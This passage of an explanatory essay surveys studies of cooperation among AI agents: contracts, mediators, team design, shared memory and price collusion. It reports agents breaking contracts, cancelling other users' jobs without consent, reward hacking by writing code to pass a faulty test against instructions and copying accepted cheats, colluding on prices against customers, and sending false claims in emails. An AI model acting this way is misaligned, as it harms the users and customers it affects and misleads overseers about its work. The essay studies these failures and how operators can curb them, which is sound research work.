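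| Reputation, fuller record | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.23 |
| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.80 |

Contracts and mediation, the two mechanisms that need no memory, did best overall. The ranking is less certain than the averages suggest, because the margins of error were 0.14 for repetition and 0.08 for mediation, and repetition came first in the trust game. Most of the lead contracts had over repetition came from the public goods game and the traveler's dilemma.

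Not every model had to be good at designing agreements, because one good proposal was often enough. In the prisoner's dilemma, 81% of proposed contracts made cooperating at least as good as defecting, whatever the partner did. In the trust game, most models managed this only 50–67% of the time. The weaker models found it easier to sign a contract than to delegate to a mediator. GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate even when the mediator was well designed, and GPT-4o sometimes recognised that delegating was the best choice but still chose partly at random to "stay unpredictable".

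Tewolde, in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, suggests that reputation may have lagged because it is harder to interpret. An agent can read the new incentives directly in a contract, but it has to use a history of other players' moves to predict what they will do. Uncertainty about other players came up in the models' reasoning about reputation 58% of the time. When the chance of another round rose from 70% to 90% in the prisoner's dilemma, the average payoff with the simpler record fell from 0.54 to 0.32, although a longer future should make a good reputation more valuable. Tewolde cautions that the ranking applies to these particular designs, and that reputation might do better if the agents shared a rule for judging one another.

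The ranking reversed in a fifth game, the stag hunt, where mutual cooperation is already an equilibrium and players only have to trust each other enough to choose it. Out of a possible 5 points, models averaged 3.67 with no mechanism, 4.33 with contracts and 4.96 with the simpler form of reputation. The weaker models again struggled with contracts, which may be more than such a simple problem needs.

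A high score is not always good for outsiders. Tewolde and colleagues describe the traveler's dilemma as a contest between two sellers, in which cooperating means keeping prices high. Customers would call this collusion, and contracts raised the score in this game from 0.06 to 0.71.

### What happened under selection

Tewolde and colleagues found that selection favoured cooperation under mediation and contracts, as it had under repetition. Replicator dynamics raised the average payoff to about 1.00 with either mechanism, compared with 0.99 for repetition and 0.02 for single games with no mechanism.

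The same process had opposite effects because the mechanisms changed which behaviour earned more. In single games with no mechanism, GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in three of the four dilemmas, lost to partners who defected, and died out. Under mediation in the prisoner's dilemma, it lost out by failing to delegate. It averaged 1.31 points while Claude averaged 2.08, slightly more than the 2 points from mutual cooperation. As GPT-4o became rarer, the remaining models met more partners who delegated, and the population's average settled at 2.00.

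Contracts had a more complicated effect in the public goods game, because payments can move a player's total outside the game's normal range. At first Qwen averaged 1.78 points, more than the 1.5 that everyone gets under full cooperation, while Claude averaged 0.85, less than everyone gets under universal defection. The researchers describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts. As the mix of models changed, Qwen lost its advantage and finished second to last. So players can have very unequal payoffs even when the average is high, at least for a while.

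This test cannot be run on reputation because replicator dynamics requires each model's payoff against each possible partner. Under reputation, a model's payoff from a partner also depends on how both behaved with others beforehand, so the payoffs can't be separated into individual match-ups. The ten-generation donor game described earlier comes closer to such a test, but each of its populations used a single model.

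Selection under contracts and mediation has the same limits as selection under repetition, because nobody could enter an agent built to draft contracts that look fair but favour its owner.

### What the instruction to maximise points implies

Tewolde and colleagues told every model to maximise its own points, because these games are dilemmas only if the players care only about points. This makes the success of contracts and mediators more convincing, since goodwill is unlikely to explain it. The models' written reasoning was mostly about their own payoffs and what counts as an equilibrium.

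But the instruction probably also lowered the baseline. Pal and colleagues found that a similar sentence made three models defect almost all the time, and some Claude models nearly always start by cooperating in Affonso's games. The average of 0.07 is therefore a poor guide to how models treat strangers when nobody has told them to be selfish, and contracts would increase cooperation less among models that would have cooperated anyway.

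The instruction also made fines work almost automatically, because it made a lost point, by definition, something to avoid. A deployed agent pays fines with its principal's money, so a fine affects its choice only if its training or instructions lead it to avoid losses to its principal, or if the principal replaces agents that incur fines.

### What enforcement still requires

In CoopEval, software applied the contract payments to the scores, so no agent could sign a contract and then refuse to pay. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann et al., 2026) tested contracts without this protection. Two agents, a supplier and a customer, negotiated a catering contract in ordinary language and then carried it out over alternating weeks of payment and production. Language models broke the contract in 16–90% of episodes with partners that kept their side of the deal,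 and continued to do so when the contracts became easier to fulfil. Instructions not to defect, or institutional incentives, reduced the rate to 2.8–13.1%, but the agents also earned much less.

Signing a contract therefore does little to restrain a profit-seeking agent unless someone can take something from it. Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) studied contracts in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* partly because people can start and end AI agents at will, so the agents may lack stable reputations. In their game, agents trade coloured chips to cross a board, and in one version, code transfers the chips that a contract promises. A player who no longer has a promised chip immediately scores zero. This penalty works because every player has a score to lose, whereas an account with no money could sign the contract in the running example, defect and keep the 2.

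A deposit solves this problem without identifying anyone. If each player hands over 1.5 before the game and loses it by defecting, an anonymous account is as safe a partner for this deal as a well-known one. Deposits also work for agents that run in parallel, because an account that makes 1,000 deals at once has to make 1,000 deposits, and it would lose all of them, not just its reputation, if it defected on everyone. The disadvantage is that an honest account would also have 1,500 tied up while the deals are open. If an agent can't afford that, a person or company has to be liable for it, and partners again need to know who that is.

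Whoever enforces the contract must also be able to tell who defected. If a defector has to pay with probability p, and a cooperator wrongly has to pay with probability e, the payment deters defection when

(p − e)t > c.

In the running example, the payment must be above 1.25 if the enforcer is right 90% of the time, and above 5 if it is right 60% of the time. If its verdicts are no better than coin tosses, no payment is large enough.

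Checking whether a supplier did good work is harder than checking whether a chip has moved. Bad luck can look like a broken promise, and Sajja and colleagues found that models rarely wrote clauses for such cases unless prompted. In one setting where prices and losses were very unpredictable, only three of nine pairs of models agreed on contracts that benefited both sides. Another model can judge unclear cases. In Wyse and colleagues' board game, a judge reread the whole negotiation before each move. They report that it was highly accurate, but the game allows far fewer kinds of dispute than an ordinary business deal.

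Finally, the agents have to trust whoever holds the deposits or makes their moves. A dishonest mediator could promise to cooperate for both players and then defect for one of them. This risk didn't arise in CoopEval, because the experiment's software followed the winning design exactly. In a real market, a stateless agent can't learn from experience which mediators keep their word, so it needs a public record of the mediator's conduct or a way to check the mediator's code.

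Contracts and mediators can therefore let thousands of agents cooperate without lasting identities, but only if the party that enforces the agreements has one. A marketplace could enforce agreements between the agents that trade on it, since it already handles their accounts and payments. Agents from different marketplaces would need an enforcer that both sides trust.

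## How the organisation of agent teams changes cooperation

A company that runs many agents itself has less need for contracts between them, because it decides which agents work together, what each can read and whose results count. These look like engineering decisions, but each one changes a condition for cooperation:

| Operator's choice | What it changes |
|---|---|
| One agent for all users, or one each | Whose gains and losses a decision takes into account |
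| Shared or separate records | How likely an agent is to know what a partner has done (q) |
| Fixed or changing teams | How likely two agents are to work together again (w) |
| Named roles | Who bears the cost of work that benefits everyone |
| Who sees whose work | Whether agents notice a defection, and what they can copy |

Fixed teams are the most direct way to make reciprocity possible because they raise w, the probability that two agents will interact again. When an operator pairs agents at random from a large pool, w is close to zero. But a high w also helps two sellers keep to an agreement to overcharge, so whether fixed teams are desirable depends on what the agents might cooperate on.

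### One agent for everyone or one each

Suppose two users share a computing budget, and the first could give up a job worth 1 to her so that the second can run a job worth 2 to him. An agent that serves only the first user has a reason to refuse, as in the donation game. An agent that serves both calculates a net gain of 2 − 1 = 1 and makes the trade. Using a single agent for both users therefore removes the dilemma without memory, reputation or contracts.

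Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, compared the two designs in 77 scenarios, usually running each one 20 times per design. Either one coordinator served every user, or each user had a separate agent. The separate agents could message one another in some runs but not in others. The users were researchers sharing an overnight budget of AI tokens, developers waiting to merge code before a deadline, patients seeking urgent appointments at a full clinic, or people placing a group order or booking. In three of these settings, the two Claude models achieved the following percentages of the best possible outcome:

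| Setting | Opus 5, coordinator | Opus 5, messaging team | Sonnet 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, messaging team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token budget | 64 | 30 | 32 | 12 |
| Merging code | 92 | 81 | 93 | 78 |
| Clinic | 84 | 71 | 74 | 65 |

For group orders and bookings, the coordinator honoured one user's special request about twice as often as the teams did. Teams that couldn't send messages did worst with the token budget, at 7% for Opus 5 and 2% for Sonnet 5.

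Few of these failures look like deliberate defection. In the token-budget setting, many agents did nothing at all. With Sonnet 5, 66% of agents took any action in teams of four, but only 10% did in teams of 16. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the share dropped from 82% to 25%. In group orders, other agents nearly always sent the special request to the agent placing the order, but that agent had the request in its context window when it ordered only 47–67% of the time. When Paliskara and colleagues reran failed Opus 5 orders with a check that made agents read their messages before paying, 73.1% succeeded, compared with 45.5% when rerun without the check.

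With the token budget, GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 never did. Runs with such interference usually had higher total scores, so the group can score well even when agents treat individual users badly.

Separate agents can also do as well as a coordinator. Paliskara and colleagues added a lead agent with no jobs of its own to the token-budget teams, and this helped at every team size. When they told the lead to rank jobs by value, teams of four and eight did better than the coordinator. At the clinic, three instructions about booking urgent patients raised the Opus 5 team's success rate from 70.5% to 95.3%. The researchers tested these instructions only on teams, so a coordinator might have improved too. Still, much of the problem seems to come from who takes responsibility for the shared result rather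 than from having separate agents.

A coordinator isn't always an option, either. Colleagues who share a budget may accept a coordinator that weighs one person's loss against another's gain, but a buyer and a seller probably won't.

### Work that nobody owns

Game theory offers one explanation for why fewer agents act in larger teams. Suppose any of n agents can pay c to fix a problem, after which every agent, including the one that fixed it, gets b. A lone agent fixes it because b is greater than c, but in a group each agent would rather somebody else paid. Game theorists call this the volunteer's dilemma. If all the agents act with the same probability, they are in equilibrium when each does equally well by fixing the problem or leaving it. For this to hold, the chance that none of the others acts must be c/b. The chance that nobody acts at all is then

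(c/b)^(n/(n − 1)).

In the running example, this is 25% with two agents and 45% with eight.

People tend to step in less often when others could do so, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) looked for the same tendency in teams of AI agents. An earlier paper by several of the same researchers, *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), covered 12 tasks and found that teams behaved less ethically than single agents running the same model.

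In the main experiment, the agents built software to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Either a single agent did the whole job or a manager divided it among eight coders, all running the same Claude model. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and sending a patient home cost $500. Of 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis. Catching 27 of them and treating nobody else would already cost an average of $1,445 per patient, so the agents could not meet both goals.

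The teams' software caught fewer cases. The gap was 59 percentage points for Claude Mythos Preview, 36 for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. Srinivasan and colleagues ran each arrangement about 30 times per model and tried several ways to close the gap. They also had another AI model read the transcripts and note whether any agent had tested the finished software, noticed harm to patients and tried to fix it. The table gives each arrangement's average gain over the ordinary team, and how much of it these three behaviours explain:

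| Arrangement | Gain in cases caught (percentage points) | Share explained by the three behaviours |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24 | 84% |
| Team with a group chat | 13, not statistically significant | 74% |
| Team with a safety lead | 26 | 76% |
| Team with a safety document | 15 | 6% |
| Team with both lead and document | 32 | 62% |

The safety lead was a coder whom the manager put in charge of the whole system's safety, with permission to change any file. The most reliable arrangement combined the lead with a written safety specification. The group chat helped some models but not others, and having agents review one another's work did not reliably help. Telling all eight coders that they were personally responsible didn't close the gap either. The volunteer's dilemma would predict this, since each of them could still leave the problem to somebody else.

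The agents may not have been reasoning this way, though. They shared a goal, and fixing a problem had no obvious downside for them. Srinivasan and colleagues point out that models learn to follow instructions closely, so a coder may simply stay within its assigned part of the work.

In a second task, agents built a news recommender that had to choose between attracting views and avoiding misinformation. Teams scored between 3 and 17 points lower than single agents, but diffusion of responsibility explained less of this gap than in the first task, and the three behaviours consistently accounted for part of it only with Opus 4.7. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap in this task and the largest in the first, so a good result on one task doesn't guarantee a good result on another. All the models were Claude models, and teams of other models may behave differently.

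Roles can also help agents that are too similar. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents read the same record and chose where to send their requests. Giving each agent a different private number provided a way to split up, and raised the average number of completed jobs (out of eight) from 6.00 to 7.25 for Sol and from 5.04 to 7.25 for Gemini. Giving all nine the same number lowered Sol's average to 5.12. Agents that choose alike can do well in the donation game, but they interfere with each other when a task requires them to split up.

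### How cheating spreads through shared work

Agents that can read one another's work can spot mistakes and reuse good solutions, but they can also copy misconduct. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on this with 20,111 agents, counting each agent once per round. The agents received programming problems with one faulty test, which every correct program would fail. Their instructions forbade code written just to pass a particular test and told them to report any task they couldn't complete as specified.

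Most of the experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, which cheated 7% of the time when working alone. In teams, agents could open a record of their teammates' code that showed whether each submission had been accepted or rejected. After seeing an accepted cheat, 94% of agents cheated, compared with 4% of those that had seen only honest work.

This resembles evolution even though the weights don't change, because agents copy strategies that pass the test. But success doesn't fully explain the copying. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, and 34% of the agents that then saw one still cheated. Vaid suggests that agents treat an accepted cheat as permission, and that even a rejected one shows them a method to use when every honest program fails. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%.

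Agents also cheated without an example to copy. In the first round, when the record was empty, 33% of team agents cheated. Vaid traced most of this to a sentence in the instructions that said code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Without that sentence, only four of 68 agents cheated.

To test how far cheating could spread from one agent, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one agent that always cheated. The share of agents cheating rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later, or to 12% if honest agents posted warnings. Cheating reached 34% of agents when the links were random and 26% when neighbours mostly shared the same neighbours. The experiment was too small to measure this difference well, but it suggests that reshuffling teams could spread cheating further.

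Warnings worked best before a cheat had been approved. In smaller teams, 20% of agents cheated after a warning about an unlabelled cheat, compared with 82% when the record had already marked the cheat as accepted.

The results don't apply to every model, since Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. All the tasks were also programming problems with a broken test, so it is unclear how often agents would copy misconduct when an honest solution could succeed.

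Lack of memory appears to have limited how much seeing an accepted cheat encouraged further cheating. Agents that continued in the same conversation cheated on a new problem 70% of the time if they had seen a cheat accepted, compared with 32% if they had not. When a fresh instance took over with only written notes, the rates were 39% and 32%.

### When cooperation is collusion

The donation game includes only the two players, but cooperation between agents can harm other people. In the traveler's dilemma, for example, the sellers' high prices would harm customers.

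In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) put four AI sellers in a simulated market for 200 rounds. In the Nash equilibrium of a single round, they all charge 1.33 and earn 0.08 each. If they all charge the monopoly price of 2.05, they earn 0.20 each. But if one seller cuts its price to 1.50 and the others don't, it earns 0.34 and they earn 0.08 each. The sellers thus face a social dilemma, though customers benefit from lower prices when the sellers fail to cooperate.

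The four agents were told to maximise long-run profit. They couldn't communicate, but they saw the last 20 rounds of prices and could leave themselves short notes. When all four ran Claude Haiku 4.5, they captured 79% of the possible gain from colluding. The figure was 72% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and 24% for a DeepSeek model. GPT-5 Nano captured none, but only because its prices drifted above the monopoly level, which did not benefit customers.

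Mixing different language models did not reliably prevent collusion. Mixed markets that included Gemini, which started with high prices, were more collusive than markets where every agent ran the same one of those models. Mixing language models with other kinds of algorithms may work better. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) found that pairs of language models colluded readily, but a language model paired with a simpler algorithm that learned by trial and error did not.

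Communication between agents can increase collusion. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) simulated a market where buyers and sellers could make offers at any time. According to the survey *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), sellers colluded much more when they could message each other, and less under regulatory oversight. A shared prompt can have a similar effect without messages. *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026) used software to repeatedly revise one prompt for two pricing agents. The survey reports that the resulting prompts led to stable prices near the monopoly level and also worked in new markets.

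Telling agents not to collude may not be enough. Lee describes an experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues in which a ban in the prompt did not reduce collusion, but outside enforcement did.

Agents also propose collusion without being asked. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,583 emails between agents running rival vending-machine businesses in a simulation. It classified 12.6% as misaligned, mostly because of false claims, and about a fifth of these involved collusion. Such agreements don't always last. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that in a later simulation, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. A cartel needs its members to cooperate, so the memory, reputation and contracts that help honest agents can also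 help a cartel survive.

### Separate instances or shared memory

The argument for keeping instances separate is mainly that separation contains damage. An instance can't copy cheating it never sees, and a false entry in one agent's records misleads only that agent. Vaid's fresh instances, which mostly lost the habit of cheating, are the best evidence for this view.

The main objection to separating instances is that they still share weights and often instructions. A third of Vaid's agents cheated with an empty record, and Lee's sellers colluded without exchanging messages. Separation can also create problems, as it did with the token budget of the silent teams in *Worse Together*. It can also fail, as it did for the OpenAI instances in the July 2026 incident.

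Shared memory makes reputation possible, and it can also save work. Anthropic's *Why multiplayer AI matters* argues that separate agents can keep information from the rest of a team, and that this does more harm the faster the team grows. Every, which built the workplace agent Plus One, started with one assistant per employee and then decided to move towards shared agents with defined jobs. Both companies have products to sell, so the clinic experiment is stronger evidence than their advice. In that experiment, agents that shared patient notes but couldn't send messages did at least as well as messaging teams for four of the five models.

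A counterargument is that a shared record spreads whatever people or agents put in it. Even a rejected cheat gives agents that read the record a working example of how to cheat, and copies that read the same advice may all rush to the same option.

An operator can share only a record of which partners kept their promises, which supports reputation without revealing anyone's methods or prices. Vaid recommends marking work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests. Deleting rejected cheats from the record might help too, but he didn't test this.

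### A fleet of purchasing agents

Suppose a software company runs purchasing agents for ten competing shops on one street, each of which sells 100 cans of drink a week. A supplier charges $1.80 a can, or $1.45 a can for orders of at least 300. Li and colleagues use this discount to illustrate harmless cooperation. Somebody has to collect the orders and divide the delivery, and this work costs $50 a week.

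In the first design, the agents keep separate records, and the company judges each one by its own shop's costs. A pooled order would save every shop $35. But organising it would cost the organising agent's shop $50, leaving that shop $15 worse off, while the other nine shops would gain $315 in total. No agent has a reason to volunteer, so the shops go on paying $1.80.

In the second design, the agents share a record of orders, and the company names one of them as purchasing lead and splits the $50 equally. Each shop saves $35 and pays $5. The supplier receives $350 less, but if one large delivery costs it $400 less than ten small ones, it gains $50. Shoppers may also gain if competition leads the shops to pass on some of the savings. Only a shop outside the fleet that still pays full price is likely to lose.

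The same shared record could support other kinds of cooperation, especially if it includes what each shop charges. The agents might secretly agree never to pay more than $1.20 a can, or they might raise the retail price from $2.50 to $3.00. In the table, the pooled order is compared with separate buying, and the other two rows are compared with the pooled order:

| What the agents do together | Ten shops | Supplier | Shoppers |
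|---|---|---|---|
| Pool their orders | +$300 | +$50 | May gain |
| Refuse to pay more than $1.20 | +$250 | −$250 | Little change at first |
| Raise the retail price to $3.00 | +$345 | Sells 100 fewer cans | −$475 |

The last row shows the result if weekly sales fall from 1,000 cans to 900. The shops' profit rises from $1,050 to $1,395. Shoppers pay $450 more for the cans they still buy, and those who stop buying lose about $25 in value.

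According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard's *Buyer beware*, joint purchasing is lawful unless someone proves that it harms competition, but enforcers presume that a buyer cartel harms it. The European Union's *Purchasing Power and Buyers' Cartels* (2022) compares such cartels to clear-cut price fixing. According to Van Bael & Bellis (2023), openness and a lack of market power count in favour of joint purchasing under EU guidelines. Ten small shops that openly pool their orders with a large supplier are therefore in a much better legal position than ten that secretly agree on a maximum price.

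The shared record could also spread fraud. If one agent got a refund by falsely reporting damaged cans, and the record marked the claim as accepted, the other nine would see how to do the same and that it seemed to be allowed. The supplier could then pay for ten false claims instead of one.

The company can get the bulk discount without most of these risks. The purchasing lead needs to know how many cans each shop wants, but not what the shop charges. Leaving retail prices out of the record won't guarantee competition, since agents that set prices can still watch what other shops charge. If those prices rose together, none of the company's clients would have a reason to complain, so somebody outside the fleet would have to check for this.
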